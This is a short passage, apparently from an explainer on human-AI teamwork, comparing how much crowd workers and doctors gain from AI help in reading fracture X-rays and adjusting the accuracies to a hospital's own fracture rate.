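The crowd workers gained about five times as much as the doctors, so a hospital relying on their average would have greatly overestimated its doctors' gain. Among people about as accurate as the AI, the two groups' estimated gains are close, which suggests that most of the difference comes from the accuracy gap. But the interval for crowd workers is wide because few of them were that accurate.

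The separate error rates let the hospital adjust the results to its own patients. If one X-ray in five shows a fracture and the error rates stay the same, the AI would be 82% accurate, the crowd workers 76% and the doctors about 86%. The crowd workers would trail the AI by 6 points instead of 15, while the doctors' lead over the AI would hardly change.
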